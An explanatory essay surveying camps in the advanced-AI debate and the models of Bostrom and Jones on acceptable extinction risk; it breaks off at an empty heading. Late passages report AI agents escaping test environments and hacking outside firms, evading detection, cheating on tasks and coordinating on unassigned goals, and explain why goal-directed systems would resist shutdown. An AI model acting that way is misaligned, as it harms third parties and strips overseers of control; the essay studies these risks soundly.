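# Factions in the debate over advanced AI and the concern each treats as decisive

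## The debate over advanced AI and how its camps have been mapped

Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, together with the successors that people expect. The public debate about it concerns how fast companies should develop it, who should control it and which of its dangers deserve attention first. The people who take part fall into recognizable camps:

- Builders hold that companies should develop advanced AI quickly, because delay costs too much.
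- Safety advocates fear that humans will lose control of it.
- Ethicists object to the harm and injustice that AI systems and companies cause now, and ask who bears it.
- Humanists care most about human agency, dignity, work and understanding, whatever the machines can do.
- Capability skeptics doubt that current kinds of AI can do, or soon will do, what their promoters claim.
- Impact skeptics accept that AI is capable but expect it to change society slowly, as earlier technologies did.
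- Geopolitical realists ask which state will gain power over the others through AI.

A few terms recur on all sides. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches skilled people across most intellectual work, though authors draw the line in different places. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Alignment means making a system's goals and conduct match what its makers or users intend. Journalists sometimes use the word more narrowly. For example, an NPR report carried by KPBS (2025) defined it as keeping AI from outsmarting humans. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes such a catastrophe. Hausenloy (2025) reported that Elon Musk put the chance of AI "killing everyone" at 10 to 20 percent.

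### From a mailing list to national politics

Builders and safety advocates started out in the same circle. In the 1990s the Extropians mailing list brought together people who wanted technology to remove the limits of human life and looked forward to a "singularity", the point at which machine intelligence would transform everything. According to Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*, its members included Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager and now a leading advocate of stopping AI development; Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who later wrote *Superintelligence*; and Shane Legg, who went on to co-found the AI company DeepMind. In 1998 Yudkowsky declared that reaching the singularity as fast as possible was "the Interim Meaning of Life". By 2001 he was trying to work out how to design a benevolent AI, but he never found an answer that satisfied him.

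Despite his growing alarm, he at first kept ties with people building AI. In 2010 he introduced Legg and Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind founder, to the investor Peter Thiel, who made the first major investment in DeepMind within weeks. Two leading laboratories were later founded partly out of fear of what another laboratory would do. Musk and Sam Altman helped found OpenAI in 2015, and according to Justen they wanted to keep Hassabis from creating an "AGI dictatorship". In 2021 seven senior OpenAI staff, who reportedly did not trust its leadership to take safety seriously, left and founded Anthropic.

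Ethicists have separate origins in the mid-2010s, when researchers in universities and AI companies began to study fairness and bias. Findings in 2016 of racial bias in facial recognition and prison sentencing tools made the work urgent. The field gained a research center, the AI Now Institute, and a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Timnit Gebru, one of its leading figures, studied bias at Google until the company fired her in 2020.

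The two lines met in public in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risk, published an open letter asking all laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) pointed out that week that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had not. Yudkowsky thought the request too weak and wrote in *Time* that "we need to shut it all down". Later that year the heads of three laboratories building the technology, Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, did sign a shorter statement from the Center for AI Safety, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

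Two groups objected. Ethicists asked why speculative dangers were getting attention that present harms had not, and a young movement called effective accelerationism dismissed the catastrophes as doomsday fantasies. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes the reaction to the pause letter as a sign of "a nascent, identity-based conflict" between people most concerned about AI's existing social effects and people most concerned about future risks. The term "identity-based" is important because the group a person belonged to had begun to matter alongside what they thought.

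By 2025 the argument had moved into national politics. Justen describes a White House in which a "Tech Right" that wanted fast development and little regulation competed with a populist base that distrusted the technology companies and had the strategist Steve Bannon as a leading voice. In July 2025 the Tech Right sought to penalize states that regulated AI. Bannon and the Republican senator Josh Hawley opposed the proposal, as did Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren, and it lost 99 to 1.

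Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) recounts the events that followed. In April 2026, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, had taught itself to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. In June, the company called for a globally coordinated mechanism to pause development. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies.

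The federal government's response was uneven. On June 2, the president issued an executive order asking developers to give the government access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before wider release, and promising that this would not become a licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department placed mandatory export controls on two Anthropic models, then lifted them on June 30, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026).

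Two open letters in late July show how far the industry had divided. On July 24, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, published a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Over 100 companies signed it. *Pacing the Frontier* followed on July 28. Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) that its signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The letter reached 1,324 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies, and Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI's chief scientist was among them.

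### The published maps

Writers have been sorting participants in the AI debate into groups since 2023, but they disagree even on the number of groups. Schneier and Sanders (2023), in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, distinguish the factions by vocabulary. Doomsayers talk about safety, reformers about ethics or integrity, and warriors about security and competition with China. Schneier and Sanders side openly with the reformers. They have no separate category for people who want AI built fast for the good it will do, and they place the investor Reid Hoffman's call to accelerate the technology among the warriors, in a passage about business interests. That omission looks worse now than it did in 2023 because the builders have since gained so much influence in Washington.

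*The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public* (Long, 2023) gives builders their own side in a three-way split between boosters, doomers and realists. Long uses three sides to show that any two can unite against the third. Doomers and realists agree that boosters play down serious risks, realists and boosters agree that extinction is not a current problem, and boosters and doomers agree that AGI may be only a few years off. Long's example is a 2023 public debate on whether AI research poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that it does. Their opponents were Yann LeCun, who thought the dangers were technical problems that engineers would solve, and Melanie Mitchell, who doubted that AI could pose such a threat in the near term and worried more about jobs and disinformation. Long at first found it hard to reconcile the arguments of LeCun and Mitchell,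 who reached the same conclusion for incompatible reasons.

The realists are the weak corner of Long's triangle. Long puts Gebru there because she worries about the power of large technology companies, and the security analyst Klon Kitchen because he worries about the power of China. Gebru's concern is a reason to restrain American AI companies, while Kitchen's can easily be a reason to help them. Altman and Amodei also have no obvious corner, because they warn of extinction while continuing to build advanced AI.

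Harvard's Berkman Klein Center also has a three-way division, the *AI Triad*, which Tran (2025) credits in *The Age of AI Anxiety* to the law professor Jonathan Zittrain. It consists of accelerationists, "safetyists" and skeptics. The skeptics are essentially the ethicists, who reject both salvation and doomsday stories and study how AI deepens existing inequality. Tran also counts Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor as skeptics. These two Princeton computer scientists argue that AI is a "normal" technology like electricity, but that claim is about how quickly societies absorb inventions and could be true in a just or an unjust world. The triad has no category for geopolitical realists or humanists.

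Justen's map is the most detailed. He discloses that his employer receives money from a major funder of AI safety work. He counts a group as a tribe if its members see AI as more than a product or a job, share core beliefs about it, feel some camaraderie, and have common infrastructure such as events, funders or forums. AI safety, the ethics camp, effective accelerationism, the Tech Right and the populist base qualify. He discusses but excludes academic researchers, the "normal technology" school and the China hawks. He observes that nobody holds conferences or lobbies for the idea that AI is normal. That is a fair reason not to call the school a faction, but its argument should still be included because it can persuade legislators without an organized group behind it.

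None of these includes humanists as a group. Krushel (2026) comes closest in *To Tell the Truth*. He reads five "voices" and then turns to philosophers such as Martin Heidegger, who warned that technology leads people to treat everything, themselves included, as a resource to optimize. But Krushel judges the five voices from the humanists' perspective and does not ask what policy humanists would want. The names these writers give to roughly the same people compare as follows.

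| Stance | Schneier and Sanders | Long | Berkman Klein Center | Justen | Krushel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builders | no separate group | boosters | accelerationists | effective accelerationists, Tech Right | sovereign accelerationists |
| Safety advocates | doomsayers | doomers | safetyists | AI safety | containment insiders (company leaders only) |
| Ethicists | reformers | realists | skeptics | Ethics & Bias, later "Bluesky AI" | materialist skeptics, structural power critics |
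| Humanists | none | none | none | no group; some of their worries appear in the populist base | outside the five voices |
| Capability skeptics | none | among the realists | none | academics, not a tribe | none |
| Impact skeptics | none | none | among the skeptics, in Tran's version | "normal technology", not a tribe | marginalist pragmatists |
| Geopolitical realists | warriors | among the realists | none | China hawks, not a tribe | none |

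Other writers divide the debate differently. From the New World's *The AI Trident* sorts people mainly by whether AI has spiritual significance for them, which puts the most committed accelerationists and the doomers on the same side. The Internet Governance Project sees two narratives, one of danger and one of a race with China, and complains that many of the big players want to believe both at once. It prefers a third, in which AI is one more stage of digitization under ordinary market constraints. Sorting by belief in AGI, attitudes to regulation or vocabulary will group the same person with different people, so none of these counts of camps should be treated as definitive. Survey evidence is a better guide to whether opinions really cluster.

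Safety advocates and ethicists are the only camps that all five maps in the table recognize in some form. A list of stances without the safety advocates would be hard to follow, because much of what the other five camps (builders, humanists, skeptics, ethicists and geopolitical realists) say is a reply to them. Narayanan and Kapoor answered the pause letter by calling its danger "speculative" and "futuristic" and a distraction from real issues. The investor Marc Andreessen counted "risk management" and "tech ethics" among the enemies of progress in a manifesto that Prospect quotes. Security hawks divide over how much they fear losing control of America's own systems.

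### The test for a decisive concern

Sorting people by the topics they discuss does not work very well, since nearly everyone discusses nearly all of them. Justen's example is the phrase "beat China", which people use to support opposite policies, so it does not explain which policy they choose. Safety advocates say regulation will help beat China by building trust in AI and speeding its adoption, while the Tech Right says leaving companies alone will do it. Both sides also cite winning as their reason on chips, which one would deny to China and the other would sell freely.

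A person's decisive concern is the only point on which a change of mind would change the policy they favor. One can find it by imagining that they became convinced they were wrong on a single point, keeping their other beliefs fixed, and asking whether they would still favor the same policy.

Proof that AI will never escape human control would not weaken an ethicist's case for the policies that Tran lists for the skeptics: bias audits of hiring software, consumer protection law that covers AI, and antitrust action against the largest companies. A hiring tool that marks down women's résumés does so under perfect human control, and the proof would not help the contractors in Kenya whom OpenAI paid low wages for traumatic work. The same proof would remove most of a safety advocate's case for licensing the most advanced models, requiring audits before release and creating an international body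 to coordinate standards. Some of that case may remain, because the safety movement has widened since 2023 to include job loss, engineered pandemics and the concentration of power in a few companies.

If both people were instead convinced that AI systems no longer discriminate and that the companies treat workers and the public fairly, the ethicist would have little left to ask for, but the safety advocate would still want the licences.

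The test works poorly for people who have two concerns of similar weight. Hausenloy divides Washington's security hawks into those who would speed America up and those who would hold China back, and argues that the choice depends on how dangerous they think AI is apart from the rivalry. Hawks at the far end would give up an American superintelligence in exchange for a verifiable agreement that China will not build one either. They would change policy if they changed their minds about either China or whether AI can be controlled. The test therefore sorts arguments more cleanly than it sorts people, and it depends on people answering honestly.

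The decisive concerns also differ in kind. Snover, a retired software engineer who took up a fellowship at the Berkman Klein Center to work on the triad, traces disputes about AI to differences over values, facts or method. The safety advocate's concern rests heavily on a prediction, which evidence could in principle overturn. A humanist may object to machines taking over human judgment even when they judge well. That objection doesn't rest on a prediction, so no benchmark result will settle it.

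### Labels that shift

Snover complains that the three camps use the same words, including "risk", "harm" and "safety", to mean different things. The names of the camps are also used inconsistently, especially "skeptic". In the stricter sense, a skeptic doubts the claims made for AI, either about what it can do or about how fast it will change society. In writing about the American right, the word often means an opponent of AI. Hausenloy calls President Trump's populist supporters "deeply skeptical" of the people building "machine gods", yet Bannon, one of the voices he cites, is not a skeptic in the stricter sense. Bannon shares the builders' forecast of an artificial superintelligence far more powerful than human beings, and he hates it. The blogger internetofbugs, in *AI Doomer Doublethink*, also claims to be a skeptic, but because AI is harming people now, which is an ethicist's reason.

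"AI safety" once referred to practical problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing, according to ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) compared it to "election integrity", a phrase that everyone endorses but each speaker defines differently. "Realist" is Long's word for a group made up largely of ethicists, and is unrelated to the realism of people who study rivalry between states. "Humanist" also appears in the title of *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto* by Jason Crawford, who founded an institute that promotes technological progress. He was one of the speakers when the Berkman Klein Center brought its three camps together in November 2025.

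## Builders and the cost of delay

Builders think that slowing AI down does harm of its own, because people die or stay poor while they wait for what it could give them. Economists call such a loss an opportunity cost, meaning the value of whatever someone gives up by choosing something else. The argument runs as follows:

1. Advanced AI will bring very large benefits, chiefly cures for disease, longer lives and much faster economic growth.
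2. Each year of delay forfeits a year of those benefits, and the people who die in that year never get them.
3. The dangers of AI are smaller than this loss, or people can only find out what they are by using the technology.
4. So companies should build advanced AI quickly, and governments should not hold them back.

Many safety advocates would accept the first two steps, at least for AI that does what its makers intend. They mostly dispute the third, which contains two claims. One is that the dangers are smaller than the loss from delay, and good evidence of greater danger should change the mind of a builder who believes this. The other is that people learn the dangers only by using AI. A builder who holds that view should change course if the worst harms turned out to be foreseeable, or if the first serious accident would leave nobody able to learn from it. Many builders add that China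 will not wait, which is a separate argument about power between states.

### From accelerationists to believers in learning by use

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is the most extreme version. Its pseudonymous founder, Beff Jezos, announced it on Twitter in May 2022. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, the response mixed praise, criticism and bafflement. Two months later, Beff offered a justification from physics in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. It starts from dissipative adaptation, the idea, associated with the physicist Jeremy England, that matter reorganizes itself to extract energy from its surroundings and so preserve itself. The movement regards intelligence and civilization as later stages of this process, and wants people to go along with it by building larger and smarter civilizations that use more energy, even if AI eventually succeeds humanity.

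How people ought to act does not follow from how matter tends to behave. A tumor also extracts energy from its surroundings and preserves itself, and nobody takes that as a reason to leave it alone. If the movement's followers answer that civilizations are worth having and tumors are not, they are relying on a judgment about what is good for people rather than on thermodynamics.

Andreessen argued from AI's benefits in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes his view that medicine is "in the stone age" compared with what people and machines could achieve together. Fortune (2023) focused on the manifesto's economic half, which describes a "techno-capital machine" of markets and innovation spiraling upward without end, and noted that Andreessen passes over hundreds of years of market crashes. His most quoted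 claim is that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and that deaths an AI would have prevented had it existed are "a form of murder". 404 Media reproduced that passage and objected that he was attacking a strawman, since hardly anyone opposes technology as such. In *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*, Marcus, writing as a techno-optimist who had founded two AI companies, replied that optimism about the long run is no reason to ignore risks or to treat people concerned about them as enemies.

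The accusation of murder also leaves out the lives a delay would save if it prevented a catastrophe, and the manifesto contains no estimate of that risk to weigh against the deaths it attributes to delay. Andreessen has not softened the accusation. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) presented the essay as a case for growth and abundance. Their firm, which also spends money on elections, reissued the conversation on January 1, 2026.

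The heads of the leading laboratories make a more concrete promise. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei imagined a "country of geniuses in a data center" that would fit a century of scientific progress into a decade. His 2026 sequel, *The Adolescence of Technology*, covers the dangers, from misaligned systems to the concentration of power, but the mathematician Haggstrom points out in *Full speed ahead!* that Amodei still insists on pushing capabilities forward. According to Cosmos Institute's *The five philosophical disagreements underneath every AI argument*, Sam Altman of OpenAI also hopes for abundance combined with redistribution. Tamay Besiroglu, whose company Mechanize wants to automate all human labor, hopes for abundance too, but expects most of it to come from ordinary work and less from scientific breakthroughs.

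Unlike Andreessen, the laboratory heads say that the danger is large. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) puts the estimates that Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk have given in interviews at about 10 to 25 percent.

Dean Ball, who drafted the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and the economist Tyler Cowen accept that AI carries real risks but think nobody can predict its development over even a few years. They therefore consider detailed stories of doom overconfident. They argue that rules written now would commit society to bad predictions and would be hard to undo. They would rely instead on institutions that respond to harms after they occur. Cosmos Institute lists liability law, standards bodies, disclosure requirements and experiments by individual states among them.

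This works well for most harms from new technology, because a court can compensate the victim of a faulty product and manufacturers learn from the judgment. It works badly when the harm leaves no functioning court. Growiec and Prettner list the lack of room for trial and error among the reasons that alignment is hard, because an AI that had taken over key decisions would not let anyone switch it off or reprogram it. So Ball and Cowen must also assume that smaller accidents will come before any fatal one and will resemble it closely enough for people to learn the right lesson. The escape of OpenAI's agents, disclosed in July 2026, fitted that assumption fairly well, although the companies they hacked bore the damage.

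### Bostrom's case for surgery

Nick Bostrom, who helped found the study of AI risk, makes the most careful version of the builders' argument. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) persuaded many people that advanced AI could end humanity, and in 2003 he had shown that even very long delays to technology could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) still thinks a catastrophe is possible, but he compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette. A patient who refuses the operation will die of the disease anyway. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly of disease and aging, and an aligned superintelligence might stop most of those deaths. Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, soon posted about the paper in *Optimal timing for superintelligence*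 (2026).

Bostrom asks only what would be best for people alive now. Philosophers call this a person-affecting view, as opposed to an impersonal view, which also counts everyone who might be born later.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. Let x be the probability that a launch kills everyone at once. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, so that people can expect to live another 1/m₀ or 1/m₁ years. Let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of life before and after. Never launching gives everyone a life worth q₀/m₀. Launching gives a chance of 1 − x of a life worth q₁/m₁. Launching is the better bet if

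x < 1 − (q₀·m₁)/(q₁·m₀)

Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left. If medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. With no change in the quality of life, the highest acceptable chance that superintelligence kills everyone would then be 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people lived another 60, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. Doubling the quality of those 60 years would raise it to 67 percent. The 97 percent figure therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption that superintelligence will cure aging.

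### When to launch

"Now or never" is an artificial choice, since safety research may make a later launch less dangerous. Bostrom's timing model assumes that the risk starts at p₀ and that safety work removes a fixed fraction g of what remains each year. The continuous rate of decline is r = −ln(1 − g), and the risk at time t is p₀·e^(−rt). Life expectancy is highest if the launch comes at

t* = (1/r) · ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

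and if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time is now.

The formula is easier to follow as a rule for whether to wait a little longer. Suppose the risk is 50 percent and safety work removes a tenth of it each year. Another year of waiting cuts the risk by about 5 percentage points. During that year 2.5 percent of people die, and a launch would have had an even chance of saving them, so waiting costs a little over 1 percentage point. Waiting is clearly worth it. By the time the risk has fallen to 19 percent, a further year gains about 2 points and costs about 2 points, so the waiting should stop. The formula gives these delays for three starting risks:

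| Share of the risk removed each year | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 95% | Risk at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | 97% |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | 31 years | 69% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years | 15 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years | 1.0% |

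The model favors an early launch when safety research progresses either very slowly or very quickly, because people die during a long wait with almost no gain in safety in the first case, and a short wait is enough in the second. Long delays make sense only in between, and mainly when the starting risk is high. As the top rows show, the model gives safety advocates the least reason to wait when alignment research is failing, unless the risk is so close to certainty that never launching is best.

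Bostrom adds complications one at a time. Valuing future years less than present ones favors a later launch because the centuries to be gained count for less, but it favors an earlier launch if life afterwards would be far better than life now. Assuming diminishing returns to extra years of life also favors a later launch. Bostrom uses a mild rate of diminishing returns from health economics, which lowers the highest acceptable risk in a simple choice between launching now and never launching only from 97 percent to about 93 percent.

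For Bostrom, the timing of a pause matters as well as its length, because he expects safety research to speed up once a system capable of AGI exists. Researchers today have to study weaker systems than the ones that will matter, but they could then examine the capable system directly and use it to help with the work. He expects a "safety windfall", with very rapid progress for weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about another year, and diminishing returns after that. A pause during this period would improve safety much more than an equally long pause earlier. He describes the best course in many of his scenarios as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers reach AGI sooner than they otherwise would and then wait some months, or a few years, before deploying it.

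Bostrom also models a developer that does not know how dangerous its system is. The true risk could be anything from 1 to 99 percent, and the developer runs a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. The tests can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk, but they still help because the developer can launch early if the system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing. Like Ball and Cowen, Bostrom wants people to learn from the real system, but he wants much of that learning to happen before the public release.

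This is very different from Andreessen's view that any deceleration will cause deaths. It also depends on someone being able to stop at the right moment. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading company uses up its lead over competitors, because it needs no new authority and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he puts the present lead at a few months, which might be enough for the first burst of safety progress and little else. He thinks the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors to check that the data centers were idle.

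Bostrom is warier of moratoriums imposed by governments or by treaty. An exemption for national security could push the work into military hands, and other states could continue in secret. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the ban, making progress dangerously fast once it ended. A brief halt could also become permanent. He assigns no probabilities to these outcomes. He also worries that a premature pause would look pointless and discredit later ones, a concern that fitted the open letter of 2023 better than it fits the systems of 2026.

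### Objections to the bet

Bostrom denies that 97 percent is an "acceptable" risk. He says the figure means only that launching at any lower risk would raise life expectancy under the stated assumptions. He adds that the simple model omits important factors, such as who gains and who loses, and that the paper supports no particular policy. This is a fair answer to people who quote the number alone, but the difficulty remains because the best launch date in the timing model can also carry a very large risk. If the starting risk is 50 percent and research removes 5 percent of the remaining risk each year, the best launch date is about nine years away, when the chance of extinction is still 32 percent.

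Much of this comes from counting only people now alive. Accelerationists often appeal to what the living owe future generations, as Prospect reported after OpenAI's board briefly dismissed Altman in 2023. Bostrom gives up that appeal, since extinction would deprive future generations of everything. He argues that a person-affecting view may be part of a sound morality even if it is not the whole, and that philosophers normally work out what each part implies. He adds that governments spend far more on present citizens than on the distant future.

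Even so, a little concern for posterity changes the answer substantially. In the case with a 32 percent risk at launch, suppose people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who comes later. Under the same model, they could then wait about 22 years instead of nine, and the risk would fall to 16 percent.

Another objection is based on a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk x could also stand for the fraction of humanity a launch would kill. In the simple model, a 97 percent chance that everyone dies is then exactly as good as killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second option monstrous, and the first looks even worse to anyone who cares whether humanity continues. Bostrom replies that deliberately killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the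 numbers match, and that people may object to such unequal outcomes. Both replies are reasonable, but in making them he concedes that life expectancy alone can't settle whether a launch is right.

Haggstrom objects to the paper on different grounds. He calls its restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish a case for haste and disown it when challenged. He also thinks the calculation ignores what people want. He expects most ordinary people would find it absurd to be asked what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a life of a thousand years. Bostrom does consider one such preference, the wish to protect one's family, but argues that it roughly cancels out, because grandparents who would wait for their grandchildren's sake are balanced by younger people who would hurry for their parents' sake. That argument leaves out anyone who cares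 about people not yet born, as Haggstrom says he does.

Haggstrom mainly demands informed consent. He concedes that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launches superintelligence. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent. A builder could answer that a ban would also bind people who had not agreed to it, including those who will die during the wait. Bostrom's analysis lends some support to that answer, because the old, the sick and the poor have the least to lose and the least time left, so a policy that prioritizes the worst-off should move faster. But it doesn't follow that laboratory heads may decide for them. Growiec and Prettner point out that the decision will probably be made by a few political leaders and chief executives whose careers suggest an unusually low aversion to this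 kind of risk.

Some critics doubt that very long lives are worth so much. On one such view, which Bostrom calls the "full cup", a person who has lived about seventy years gains little from living longer. This view would justify much longer delays, because without them the young would risk losing a normal lifespan for an extension of little value. Bostrom answers that people undervalue extra years because they associate them with frailty. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is decent evidence that old people want to go on living, but not that they would risk everyone else's life to do so.

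Superintelligence may also not be the only way to cure aging. Bostrom accepts that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years, they could postpone AGI for 50 years with fewer deaths than a ten-year delay would cause under current conditions. He doubts that weaker AI will lower death rates quickly, because clinical trials and worldwide distribution take time. Yet in his main models the death rate drops as soon as superintelligence is launched, with no time allowed for testing or manufacturing its treatments. He examines how a medical breakthrough would affect the timing of the launch but never estimates how likely one is, and the case for hurry depends on that estimate.

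### How much danger growth can justify

Builders promise longer life and greater wealth, but wealth does much less to justify a risk of extinction. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of ending humanity in each year of use, and asks how long society should keep it running. In his model, as people get richer, each further gain in consumption matters less and they have more to lose by dying. Society should stop using the AI when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which is 10 in this example. Estimates for the United States put a year of life at about $250,000 and a year's consumption at about $40,000, so a year of life is now worth roughly 6 years of consumption.

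The result then depends on how fast the benefit of extra wealth declines, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, however rich a person already is. Consumption would have to grow 55-fold before the value of a year of life reached 10. That would take 40 years of running the AI, with a one in three accumulated chance of extinction. At a coefficient of 2, consumption would have to grow by only 57 percent, and society should stop after four and a half years, with an accumulated risk of 4 percent. If the yearly danger is 2 percent instead of 1, nobody should switch the AI on, even at a coefficient of 1.

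In a second model Jones treats extinction as a single risk, taken at the moment of adoption, and allows for AI that also saves lives by halving the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The largest risk worth taking comes out as follows:

| Coefficient of risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, deaths halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, deaths halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
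| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

The figure of 7.1 percent for infinite consumption is surprising, but it follows from the ceiling on well-being at a coefficient of 2. On Jones's scale, people today are at 6 out of a possible 7, so no amount of wealth can add more than one point, and ordinary growth will supply part of that anyway. Saving lives has no such ceiling. It lowers the chance of dying, which extinction risk raises, so the gain does not shrink as people get richer.

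Jones's model also complicates the objection about future people, because it counts them. Giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk if AI brings only wealth, but raises it above 90 percent if AI also halves the death rate, since so many later generations would enjoy the longer lives. This result deserves little trust as a guide to policy, because it assumes that without AI the death rate would stay at 1 percent forever. Over the very long future that the result depends on, other medical progress would have plenty of time to lower that rate.

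Growiec and Prettner reach much smaller numbers. They compare ordinary growth of 1.75 percent with growth of up to 40 percent under an AI that has taken over economic decisions, and ask what chance of immediate extinction a planner acting for all of humanity would accept. With 30 percent growth and future well-being discounted at 3 percent a year, the planner would accept a 45 percent chance if the coefficient is 1, 0.28 percent if it is 1.5 (the value they consider realistic), and about 0.001 percent if it is 2. At 0.7, well-being grows so fast with wealth that the planner would accept any risk short of certainty.

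These results point in the same direction as Jones's, but the smallest figures depend heavily on how Growiec and Prettner set the scale. Their results fit a world in which people today consume about 47,000 times the amount at which life would be worth nothing. At a coefficient of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's work, which uses American estimates. When life is valued so highly and the benefit of wealth is already so close to its ceiling, almost no risk is worth taking. Jones's figures of 2 to 5 percent are therefore a better guide to how much risk growth alone can justify. Growiec and Prettner also leave longer lives out of the calculation, so their result does not answer Bostrom.

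These models weaken the case of builders who argue from wealth if the risk is the 10 to 25 percent that the laboratory heads have themselves suggested. At a coefficient of 2 or 3, that risk is far more than faster growth, or even unlimited consumption, would justify. It falls just within the acceptable limit if AI also halves the death rate. The case for going ahead therefore depends on Amodei's promise of cures, because Besiroglu's automated economy would not be enough on its own.

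Even then, the models show only that building advanced AI would be better than never building it. Jones leaves out the option of waiting while research makes the technology safer, which he says may be the best choice. He also holds the level of danger fixed, although society could pay to reduce it. His later paper, *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?* (2025), uses the Covid pandemic as a yardstick. The United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of its national income, through reduced economic activity, to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

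## Safety advocates and the loss of human control

Bostrom and Jones put the chance of catastrophe into their models as a given number. Safety advocates have an argument for why that number is high:

1. A very capable AI system could have almost any goal.
2. Most goals give such a system reasons to gain power and to stop people from shutting it down.
3. Current training does not reliably produce the goals that developers intend.
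4. Once a system can overpower people, nobody can undo a failure.
5. Competition keeps any one company from slowing down until it has solved these problems.

Ethicists charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, which could be true even if all five steps hold.

### Goals and power

Philosophers call the first step the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom, its best-known defender, holds that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal. His example is a machine that applies superhuman ability to making paperclips. Intelligence alone wouldn't lead the machine to conclude that paperclips aren't worth making, because it would have to care about something else to reach that judgment. People, too, can follow a moral argument and remain unmoved by it. The thesis is only a claim about what is possible, so it becomes alarming only if developers can't rule out the bad goals.

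The second step is that nearly any goal gives a system a reason to stay on, since it can't cure a disease, for example, after someone has switched it off. Suppose ten final outcomes are possible, and shutdown leads to one of them while staying on leaves the other nine open. If each outcome is equally likely to be the best one for the system's goal, shutdown is best one time in ten. With a thousand outcomes, it is best one time in a thousand. Money and computing power are useful for much the same reason, because they put more outcomes within reach.

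Nobody draws an AI's goals at random, though, and the reasoning applies only to systems that plan toward results in the world. A system that answers a question and then stops has nothing to protect. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who is now a leading safety advocate, has built a research program on this point. *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that tries to understand the world without pursuing goals in it and could also monitor systems that do. Critics doubt it will be ready in time, because frontier capabilities advance quickly and are expensive to match. Meanwhile, companies keep building agents because customers will pay more for a system that finishes a task than for one that explains how to do it.

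Bengio writes in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that in the incidents of 2026, agents tried to evade detection, escaped the environments meant to contain them and worked together toward goals nobody had specified. Some of this was cheating on assigned tasks, which is better evidence that training fails to produce the intended behavior than that AI systems want power for its own sake.

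### What training leaves in a model

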